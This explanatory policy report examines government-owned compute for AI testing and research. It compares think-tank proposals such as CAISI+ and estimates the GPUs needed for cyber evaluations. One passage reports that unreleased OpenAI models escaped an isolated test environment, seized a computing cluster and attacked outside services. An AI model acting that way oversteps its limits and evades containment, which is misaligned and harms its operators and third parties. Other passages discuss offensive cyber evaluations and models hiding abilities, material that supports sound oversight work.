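# Government-controlled compute for testing AI, for research and for national laboratories

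## What is government-controlled compute, and what is it for?

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Government-controlled compute is compute whose use a government can decide, because it owns the machines, has reserved capacity on them or has a legal claim to them. Several policy reports recommend that governments acquire more, so that public bodies can test AI systems and do research without depending entirely on the companies that build them. Some governments also want compute to train or deploy the most capable models before a rival does. Compute for that purpose is called "racing buildout" below. The two purposes are easy to confuse because both need the same chips.

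### The basic terms

People count compute in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Here, "GPU" means any AI accelerator chip. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, usually Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s.

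During training, chips process a very large amount of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so companies guard the weights of their frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. Other developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models.

Inference means running a trained model. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word, and every token takes some compute. Test-time compute is the amount a model may use on one attempt at a task. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) points out that more compute at this stage can help a model solve hard problems, especially in mathematics and programming. A tester who allows too few tokens may therefore underrate the model.

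An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluations in this report mainly test for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that run evaluations.

AISI ran one such test in November 2026 on Zero Energy, a mock company network with strong security controls that it had spent five months building. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike an earlier and easier range, this one had no deliberately planted way in. The testers had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra try to break into the network 12 times without human help. The model succeeded every time, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing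 its own tools. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage. If the median is a fair guide, all 12 runs cost about $2,000, very little compared with the cost of five months of skilled labour.

Evaluations use compute partly because testers repeat them. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier test, a 32-step simulated attack that would take a person about 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, a tester would have a 30 percent chance of seeing the ability in one attempt and about a 97 percent chance of seeing it at least once in ten.

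AISI's guide for other evaluators lists what they need besides the model itself: an isolated place to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to the companies that serve the models, and compute to host models directly. Hosting the largest open-weight models means running inference on the scale of a supercomputer.

### Who holds the compute now

Companies own most of the world's compute. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts 74.4 percent of the world's compute in the United States and almost 94 percent of that in private ownership. Privately owned compute in the United States was therefore about 70 percent of the world total, and compute there with any other kind of owner, including universities, was a little under 5 percent.

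Those decimals suggest more precision than the data can support. The country figure agrees with Epoch AI's count of GPU clusters, which gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent in May 2025, but such counts miss a lot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of one such dataset, estimates that it covers only 10 to 20 percent of global capacity. The shift from public to private is much less doubtful. Within that dataset, the private share rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share is probably lower still.

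The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, so the gap between them widened by about 40 percent a year. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had 22 percent of the performance of the largest known company machine, Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's xAI.

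Epoch AI has a newer estimate, based on chip sales, that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate doesn't list governments separately, so their compute falls within the remaining 29 percent, along with that of Chinese companies, smaller cloud firms and xAI. Two labels in such data are easy to misread. Nvidia attributes about 15 percent of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States support, but companies appear to own most of them. "China" as a category of owner means Chinese companies and doesn't imply that the state owns the chips.

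OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Governments can rent too, so a government that owns few chips may still have access to a lot of compute.

### Degrees of control

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty, which rests on jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which depends on being able to see what a system is doing and having the authority to direct it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, also distinguishes jurisdiction from control. A government that claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control it, because control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

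For any arrangement, it helps to ask who can refuse the work, who can interrupt it and who can watch it. The answers below are typical, but a particular contract or statute can change them.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Who can interrupt | Who can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine the state owns, run by the agency that needs it | The agency itself | The agency, or a contractor that operates the machine | The agency and its contractors |
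| Time on a national laboratory's machine | Whoever allocates the hours | The laboratory, for repairs or more urgent work | Laboratory staff |
| Reserved cloud capacity | The provider, until it signs | The provider, through a fault or a breach of contract | The provider sees the volume and timing of use, and possibly the content |
| Credits that companies donate | The donor, at each renewal | The donor, within the terms of the gift | The same as for reserved capacity |
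| Tests on the developer's own servers | The developer | The developer, at any moment | The developer, down to each prompt |

Owning compute gives a government the most control over it, but that control has limits. The state still buys its chips, and most advanced ones are designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea. This is one reason *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats national control as a matter of degree. A more immediate limit is access to models. A government with its own hardware doesn't need a cloud company's permission to use it and can run any open-weight model, but it can run a closed frontier model only if the developer hands over the weights. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with its safeguards off, only because OpenAI let it.

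The government owns the national laboratories' machines, but an agency that wants time on one can be in a position more like a renter's. In the US, the laboratories belong to the Department of Energy (DOE) and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so DOE decides whether CAISI gets hours on a laboratory machine. A president can overrule DOE more easily than anyone can overrule a private supplier.

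When the government reserves capacity from a supplier, its access is protected by a contract. If the supplier breaks the contract, a court may award damages, but usually only after the test has stopped. The supplier may also have a stake in the test's result. Amazon and Google provide most of Anthropic's compute, and Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave provide most of OpenAI's, so an agency that rents from one of them could be testing a model made by its supplier's major customer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference among the risks of relying on data centres that are abroad or foreign-owned.

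Government-controlled compute does not include donated credits or the developer's own servers, but public bodies rely on both. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a publicly funded pool that researchers apply to use, combines federal machines with cloud credits from firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Testing on the developer's servers keeps the weights with the developer and gives the tester the newest model, but it also lets the developer read the test questions. The developer could then train its next model to do well on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score would no longer be a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

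### Telling testing compute from a racing buildout

Four questions help separate the two: what the machine is for, how large it is compared with what frontier training requires, who allocates time on it, and how easily someone could use it for something else.

The European Union has "AI factories" that give researchers, startups and smaller firms access to computing power, and it plans "gigafactories" for training and deploying frontier models, according to interface, a European think tank. Each gigafactory would have the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s, while Nagar and Eaves put the whole NAIRR pilot at about 5,000.

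A public machine can be far smaller than the leading private one and still be large enough to train a frontier model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. On paper, a machine with 22 percent of Colossus's performance would therefore have been about twice as fast as the largest run of its time required. That comparison leaves out the experiments that precede a final run, and peak speed overstates what any machine achieves in practice.

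This makes it more important who allocates computing time. EuroHPC, the European programme that shares supercomputers among member countries, admits companies only if they commit to publishing their results. A firm racing its competitors would be unlikely to accept that, so the rule itself filters out some companies. At the gigafactories, by contrast, public money is to cover about a third of each site's capital cost, and whoever pays the rest will presumably expect a say in who uses the site.

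Repurposing is the hardest of the four to judge, because the same GPUs can run both safety tests and training. A frontier training run needs very many GPUs in one place with fast links between them, so a single large cluster is easier to convert than a pool spread over several sites and several companies' clouds. Allocation rules can also slow a switch, but the government can change them. Companies have used public machines to train models before. Nagar and Eaves report that engineers trained some of Huawei's Pangu models on supercomputers at China's state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory.

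### Three futures

The value of testing compute depends on which danger turns out to matter most. In a misalignment future, the main danger is AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. In a misuse future, it is people who use AI to do harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. In a rivalry future, it is states that compete over AI, each afraid that another will take the lead. Egan and colleagues cite versions of all three in arguing for a stronger government role, namely loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the contest with China for leadership.

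These futures can overlap, and a single result can be relevant to all of them. Criminals could use a model that breaks into a well-defended network, states could use it as a weapon, and it would be hard to contain if it acted on its own. The futures differ in which problem is most serious, and that determines what a government would most want its compute to do.

Nobody knows which one is coming, but a government has to choose before it finds out. Egan and colleagues argue that a wait-and-see approach will fail for many AI risks because effective safeguards take time to develop. A machine also takes time to buy and install.

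### No-regret options and hedges

A no-regret option is a measure worth its cost in every future under consideration. A hedge has a net benefit in some futures and a net loss in others. The invented numbers below show benefit minus cost, compared with doing nothing, in arbitrary units.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A (no-regret) | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Option B (hedge) | −3 | −1 | +10 |
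| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option A beats doing nothing whatever the odds, so a government can adopt it without a forecast. The case for Option B, a hedge, depends on how likely the rivalry future is. If that future has probability *p* and the other two are equally likely, Option B is worth 12*p* − 2 on average and Option A is worth 1.5 − 0.5*p*. Option B therefore beats doing nothing only if *p* is above one in six, and beats Option A only if *p* is above 28 percent.

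Calling a measure "no-regret" compares it only with doing nothing, so a government that chose Option A might well wish it had chosen Option B if the rivalry future came about. The label also depends on which futures are in the table. If the table included one in which AI progress stalls, Option A could show a loss there. A measure can also start as a no-regret option and become a hedge as it grows, because the first few thousand GPUs may let a testing body do work it otherwise could not, while the next hundred thousand cost far more and may add much less.

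## Who recommends it, and what exactly do they ask for?

Proposals for publicly funded AI compute were first meant to help universities. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, called for a national research resource because few researchers outside the large technology companies could afford the machines needed for advanced work. In January 2023 a federal task force turned the idea into a plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which it estimated would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Both bodies mainly wanted to let more people do AI research, and testing the companies' models was at most a side benefit.

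From late 2024, a newer group of reports responded to a different problem. The British and American governments had set up bodies to test frontier models, but the companies that built the models still had most of the money, staff and expertise for this work. The reports all argue that the US government should be able to judge AI systems itself, but they differ considerably on whether that requires compute, how much, and who should hold it.

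### A base camp, mostly on private machines

The broadest proposal comes from Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. The other two authors are Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the 2021 commission, and Jason Matheny, who sat on it and by then headed the research organisation RAND. They want the US government to take formal responsibility for evaluating two threats: what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, and loss of control over a misaligned model. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the best humans at most cognitive tasks, and take no position on how near it is.

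They call the capacity to assess the worst dangers and prompt countermeasures the "base camp". They distinguish it from a push to the "AGI summit", and leave open whether governments should ever make that push, either themselves or through companies. This distinction is close to the one between compute for testing and a buildout of compute for racing.

Zelikow and his co-authors see no prospect of public institutions matching the companies' capital, workforce and know-how. They therefore recommend targeted investment in the national laboratories and expect companies to do most of the work in partnership with the government. If the partnership ran short of hardware, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to claim chips or pool several companies' compute. They don't say how many GPUs the base camp needs or what it would cost.

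That omission matters because the work they describe ranges from cheap to very expensive. In the cheapest work, evaluators run a model that a company has already built, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on extra data. A government could do this with a small cluster. They also describe much more expensive work, in which governments would design and train models for their "capacity to do terrible harm", to learn what an enemy might build and how to detect it. They accept that governments would have to pay for these training runs, and that security work would compete with companies' own projects for the same data centres. A government that did this work might end up training large models of its own, and a rival state would have trouble telling that apart from an AI race.

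### Budgets in which compute is a small item

Egan and colleagues ask for money, staff and access to models, but for little compute. They want the White House to make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, and Congress to fund it properly and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. They also want officials to have a plan ready for making information-sharing and testing compulsory if voluntary cooperation breaks down. An appendix sets out a CAISI budget of $59.2 million a year. Of that, $34.2 million would pay for 100 employees at about $342,000 each, including benefits and overheads, $20 million would go on contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million, or 8 percent, would go on compute.

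The shortage that worries them is of staff. The 2025 budget request from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, listed a top salary of $164,000 for AI evaluation jobs. OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team.

Still, $5 million would buy a useful amount of compute. At an illustrative price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, it would rent roughly 190 to 285 GPUs for a year. Egan and colleagues don't specify whether CAISI should buy, rent or borrow the GPUs, so CAISI could spend all of the money renting from a cloud company.

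The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that publishes policy proposals, has issued two memos on the subject. The later one, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, appeared some time after July 2025. It proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development centre to evaluate models, develop standards and advise on export controls. An outside organisation runs such a centre for a federal agency, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, and can offer better pay than the civil service.

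Here too the main attraction is recruitment, since new PhDs often earn twice the federal pay cap at AI companies. The memo treats compute as a running cost. The budget would have to cover buying GPU clusters or renting them from cloud firms, and evaluation would need "millions of dollars a year in compute". Building an industry-scale model from scratch, by contrast, can cost tens or hundreds of millions. The laboratory could start as a prototype with a few dozen people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a similar centre with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, but doesn't estimate its cost.

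### A secure machine for hosting weights

The Federation of American Scientists' earlier memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (mid-2025), proposes expanding CAISI into a larger body called CAISI+. The memo, written by a fellow on the federation's AI policy programme, is the only document in the group that both makes a government machine a main recommendation and gives its size in GPUs.

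The author argues that some tests need full access to a model's weights, so the tester has to host the model, which foreign states would like to steal or sabotage if it is a frontier model. Some tests also involve secret data, for instance on nuclear weapons design. CAISI+ would therefore need a core facility cut off from outside networks and built to Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's scale for protecting weights, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Less sensitive tests could run on DOE laboratory machines. The author warns that without the secure facility, CAISI+ could not host weights at an acceptable risk of theft, and its evaluations would be severely limited.

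The core facility does not need to be large. The author cites other researchers' estimate of 128 to 512 GPUs. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, so even 512 GPUs would be only about 3 percent of that number.

CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. These sums cover not just the cluster but also 80 to 150 technical staff, a research programme and a unit that would send emergency warnings directly to the president. CAISI was receiving about $10 million a year at the time.

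The timetable looks optimistic. The author wanted full operation by early 2027, but under the plan, construction of the SL5 facility would start 12 to 18 months in, with full capacity from month 18. That leaves about six months to build a facility more secure than any existing data centre or AI company.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was still asking for such a cluster. It wants defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres such as RAND to build a prototype in a government facility, at SL5 or one level below. It cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale version. Companies could move their most sensitive weights there in an emergency, and testers could examine dangerous models with less risk of an escape like the one in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models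 broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI firm Hugging Face.

A government could also protect weights by making companies secure their own systems. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways of doing this, from binding legal standards to self-regulation with some government help. They judge legal standards the most likely to stop foreign states but the heaviest burden on industry. If such standards worked, fears of theft would be a weaker reason to move weights to a government site. The government would still have a reason to want a place where the developer can't watch the test.

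### Hardware for checking how others use theirs

The Institute for Progress also asks for hardware that has little to do with testing models. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They worried that AI systems would soon automate AI research. The institute assessed their argument and made 23 recommendations. Several concern verification, meaning ways to check what another company or country is doing with its chips without seeing its secrets.

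The institute wants a new consortium, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry, to set up shared testbeds with hardware that companies donate. People who develop verification devices need real chips to build on, tamper with and break. According to the institute, a single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions.

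The institute also proposes a contest in which each team receives a cluster drawing less than a megawatt of power. Teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, then win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for catching another team breaking them. The last step would be a pilot data centre to show that the separate devices work together on frontier workloads at a reasonable cost.

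Much of this compute would not be controlled by the government. Companies would supply the hardware and a consortium would run it. The institute says the consortium could exist without government involvement, although it advises against that. The same report recommends that CAISI be able to pay for compute for the companies' own alignment teams, which work on making models behave as intended. Public money would then fund safety research on machines that stay in private hands.

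### Compute for using AI

Some documents cited in support of compute for testing AI ask for compute for other purposes. The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), gives CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, but its measures on compute mostly serve other users. It calls for partnerships with technology companies to expand the NAIRR pilot, new standards for high-security data centres, and agreements to give the Defense Department priority access to private computing in a national emergency. It does not set aside a machine for CAISI, and much of its infrastructure chapter is about helping companies build data centres faster. Egan and colleagues describe the plan as a high-level blueprint with gaps in implementation.

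RAND's 2025 work on AGI also gives only thin support for government-controlled compute. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a sudden decisive weapon, shift the balance of power, teach non-experts to make weapons, act as an independent agent, or set off a destabilising race. The testimony mentions "sufficient compute", but its purpose is to let military and intelligence staff experiment with AI and find uses that would help in a military competition.

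*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a crisis exercise. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. They concluded that the government needed to be able to judge such technical claims. The report's published takeaways contain no call for government compute. When participants discussed removing bottlenecks, they meant the companies' bottlenecks, and they often favoured capital investment and looser energy rules.

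### The proposals side by side

| Author and date | Who would hold the compute | How much | For which work | Futures in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikow and colleagues, December 2024 | National laboratories for a small part, companies for most | No amount given | Threat evaluation and countermeasures, possibly training harmful models | All three |
| Mitre, March 2025 | Not specified | "Sufficient" | Trying out national security uses | All three |
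| Federation of American Scientists, CAISI+ memo, mid-2025 | CAISI+, with extra time on DOE machines | 128 to 512 GPUs, plus a DOE pool of unstated size | Tests that need weights or secret data | Mainly misalignment and misuse, on any timeline |
| White House, AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly companies | No amount given | Academic research, military needs in an emergency | Mainly rivalry |
| Federation of American Scientists, national laboratory memo, after July 2025 | A new laboratory under Commerce, which would buy or rent | Millions of dollars a year | Evaluation, standards, export controls | Mainly rivalry |
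| Predd and colleagues, October 2025 | No request | None | None | Mainly rivalry, with loss of control in dispute |
| Egan and colleagues, November 2025 | Not specified | $5 million a year | CAISI's evaluations | All three |
| Institute for Progress, August 2026 | A government facility for the secure cluster, a consortium for the rest | $37 million to $50 million for a secure pilot, perhaps tens of millions for testbeds | Protecting weights, risky tests, verification | All three, and one where automated AI research never takes off |

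### How far they agree

The reports agree most closely on the size of CAISI's budget. Egan and colleagues propose $59 million a year, the Institute for Progress at least $84 million, and the CAISI+ report $67 million to $155 million. These are about six to more than fifteen times CAISI's funding in mid-2025.

The idea that governments need independent testing recurs across these reports, but there is much less agreement on compute, partly because the authors want it for different jobs. A government could fund any one of a small secure cluster for hosting weights, a cloud account for routine tests, a set of servers to take apart, or a run of experiments with deliberately harmful models, without funding the others. Only the CAISI+ author and the Institute for Progress ask for a dedicated government facility.

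None of the eight documents proposes that a government build a cluster to train the most capable model. The largest GPU count any of them gives for a testing machine is 512, about one four-hundredth of the 200,000 in xAI's Colossus at the time of the CAISI+ memo. The one qualification is that Zelikow and colleagues state no upper limit for the harmful-model work they describe.

The reports are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Two people who wrote the Hoover essay served on the 2021 commission, and one of them ran RAND. The essay, the CAISI+ memo and the Institute for Progress report all take their security levels from RAND. The memo's estimate of 128 to 512 GPUs is for a "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster", and the Institute for Progress adapted a diagram from a 2024 design with almost the same name by the researcher Lennart Heim. The reports seem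 to be repeating one idea that has circulated within a small community. The idea may still be good, but each new report that repeats it adds little evidence.

### One future or several

Zelikow and colleagues make the clearest case for a recommendation that holds across different futures. They decline to forecast AGI, name both misuse and loss of control, worry about hostile states throughout, and want the base camp in every case. The CAISI+ memo makes the narrower claim that its plan holds up on a range of timelines. A plan can suit both early and late arrival of dangerous AI and still prepare for the wrong danger, although the memo covers several dangers.

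The Institute for Progress comes closest to an explicit no-regret test. Among its criteria for near-term measures is that they should "impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits" even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. This is looser than a true no-regret test, because a low-cost measure would pass even if it brought no benefit, though such a measure is really a small hedge. The institute also lists its secure cluster among the measures for extending the US lead over China, so it justifies the cluster on both safety and competitive grounds.

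Proposals that assume a contest between states often include similar testing work, but they place it in a different kind of institution. The proposed national AI laboratory would look for security flaws in American models and also support a department that promotes their export. The memo presents these aims as complementary, on the grounds that foreign buyers will trust products that have passed a credible test. The aims would conflict, however, if a test found something embarrassing. A laboratory set up to address misuse or misalignment would have less reason to withhold such a result.

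The RAND exercise offers a little evidence about what people can agree on when they disagree about the future. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. But the group as a whole stressed the government's need to understand frontier AI at home and abroad. Six runs of one scenario can't establish much, but the reports also agree more on the government's need to be able to judge AI than on the hardware it should have.

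Planning for several futures can also lead to entirely different priorities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend measures to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, and they reject both racing towards it and slowing it down. Their priorities are making the AI ecosystem more resilient and countering rivals' AI-enabled military forces.

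## How much compute do testing and safety research need?

Testing bodies and safety researchers do three kinds of work, which need very different amounts of compute. A tester only has to run a model to evaluate it, but may fine-tune it to find out whether it has abilities that it hides or refuses to use. A researcher studying how an unwanted trait arises may have to train models from scratch. On the assumptions below, a large round of evaluations takes about 11,000 GPU-hours, fine-tuning one large model takes about 2,000, and a training run near the frontier takes about 79 million.

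### What longer runs reveal

Evaluators commonly give a model a fixed allowance of tokens for each task and stop it when the tokens run out. AISI has measured how much the size of this allowance affects the result. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger allowances than usual on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The models were three successive generations from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team also used data AISI had already collected on two cyber benchmarks. One has 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The other is The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed.

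Each model made five attempts at each task. On the five main benchmarks, it then made a second set of five. In one set the testers told it whether each answer was correct, and in the other they told it nothing. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if it kept giving the same answer. Software condensed the record of the model's work whenever it grew too long. The team deliberately kept these methods simple, so the results are a lower bound on what the models could do.

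| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual allowance (tokens) | Allowance in the study | Effect of the larger allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (software) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
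| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |
| Capture-the-flag (cyber) | 71 | not given | 50 million | All ten models still improving at the limit |
| The Last Ones (cyber) | 1 | not given | 100 million | Three of five models still improving at the limit |

The gains are averages, and they varied widely between models. Where the usual allowance is a range, the gains are measured from the top of that range. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks.

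AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same line of research, reports a much larger gain on the two software benchmarks, about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible if most of the gain comes before 7 to 16 million tokens, the limit in the most generous published tests.

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and the next 10 million added a third of a point. AISI thinks longer runs help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack, and help little where feedback is weak. In HealthBench, models write medical answers without tools, and another model marks them against criteria that doctors wrote.

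Even there, the HealthBench score rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same allowance among ten separate attempts and counted a question as passed if any attempt passed. That scoring rule is generous for medical questions, since a patient with ten different answers would not know which one to believe, but it is more reasonable for dangerous abilities because an attacker can often see which attempt worked.

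### Cyber tests need the most tokens

The cyber results matter most to a government testing body. AISI reports that models solved about 8 percent of the capture-the-flag tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens, and that some of these took as many as 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded all of these tasks as beyond the models' ability. The newest models scored even higher with 100 million tokens or more.

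AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is its estimate of how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For the leading models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with an allowance of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, or 20 times the compute.

The token allowance also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the horizon on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government that tests with a small allowance may therefore underestimate the current danger and expect the next one later than it will arrive.

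Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, and compared the time each would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. Each doubling of the human time multiplied the tokens by 1.6 to 2. AISI's rule of thumb is that a minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions and a week's work billions. That rule is best treated as very rough, because it implies that a week's work takes about 1,000 times the tokens of an hour's work, while the fitted trend implies at most 40 times for a 40-hour week. Still, in an Epoch AI test where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

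Making many short attempts instead of a few long ones works less well as a way to save compute when testing the newest models. McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of splitting an allowance shrank with each model generation on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. AISI is trying to predict the results of long runs from runs that use less compute. This would reduce the compute a testing body needs, but AISI has not yet shown that it works.

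### Are 128 to 512 GPUs enough?

The Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ memo shows no calculation for its estimate of 128 to 512 GPUs, which it credits to "other researchers" who had "hypothesized" it. The most likely source is Lennart Heim, whose 2024 design has almost the same name as the memo's cluster. The figure is therefore an informed guess, and it predates AISI's results on long runs.

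It is possible to check the guess with some arithmetic. Suppose a testing body has AISI's 78 cyber tasks, gives a model 10 attempts at each and allows 50 million tokens per attempt. (McFadyen and colleagues list 71 tasks, which would make the totals about 9 percent smaller.)

78 × 10 × 50 million = 39 billion tokens

If each GPU processes 1,000 tokens a second, this takes 39 million GPU-seconds, or about 10,800 GPU-hours. A cluster of 512 GPUs would finish in 21 hours, and a cluster of 128 in three and a half days. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the whole round would cost $22,000 to $33,000.

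The assumed speed is the weakest part of this calculation. Larger models run more slowly, and chips process input text faster than they generate output. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) rereads the record of its work at each step, and AISI's token counts include that rereading. When the server can reuse stored results from earlier readings, as it often can, rereading takes very little compute. The speed could plausibly be well above or below 1,000 tokens a second, so the table varies it by a factor of ten each way.

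| Tokens per attempt | Tokens per second per GPU | GPU-hours | Time on 128 GPUs | Time on 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 10,000 | 1,100 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 50 million | 1,000 | 10,800 | 3.5 days | 21 hours |
| 50 million | 100 | 108,000 | 35 days | 9 days |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 21,700 | 7 days | 2 days |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 217,000 | 71 days | 18 days |
| 1 billion | 100 | 2.2 million | 23 months | 176 days |

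If a company gives testers a model 30 days before release, 512 GPUs are enough in every case but the last. With 128 GPUs, the testers would miss the deadline in half of the cases.

These totals overstate the compute needed for one round, because they assume that every attempt uses its full allowance. Most attempts use less. Successful ones stop early, and in the AISI study many unsuccessful ones ended when the model began repeating itself. But a testing body will want more than one round, because it may receive several versions of a model, need to rerun tests after a software fault, and have other dangers to examine besides hacking. At 1,000 tokens a second, 512 GPUs could complete 34 rounds in 30 days at 50 million tokens per attempt, but fewer than two at a billion.

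If every attempt by every model on all seven benchmarks in AISI's own study had run to its limit, the total would have been about 510 billion tokens. At the same assumed speed, that would take eleven and a half days on 512 GPUs. This is an upper limit for a study of a dozen models, so a testing body examining one model would have considerable spare capacity.

More GPUs also can't do much to shorten a single attempt, since each step depends on the one before. If an attempt runs at 1,000 tokens a second, a billion tokens take 11.6 days. The testers could run hundreds of attempts in parallel, but a 30-day window would leave time for only two, one after the other. A mistake in the set-up might not show until the first had finished.

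A cluster that is big enough now may soon be too small. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months and token use grows in proportion, the token allowance needed for the hardest tasks would rise from 50 million to a billion in about 20 months. This would take about 29 months if token use grows more slowly, at the bottom of AISI's range, and could take little more than a year on the steeper trend AISI found with larger allowances. Better chips and more efficient software would offset some of this growth.

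The estimate therefore holds up fairly well at its upper end. The lower end looks barely enough for cyber testing, though it would be enough for shorter tests. Extra GPUs also help only if testers have tasks difficult enough to use them on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, that the abilities that could speed up AI research are becoming harder to measure.

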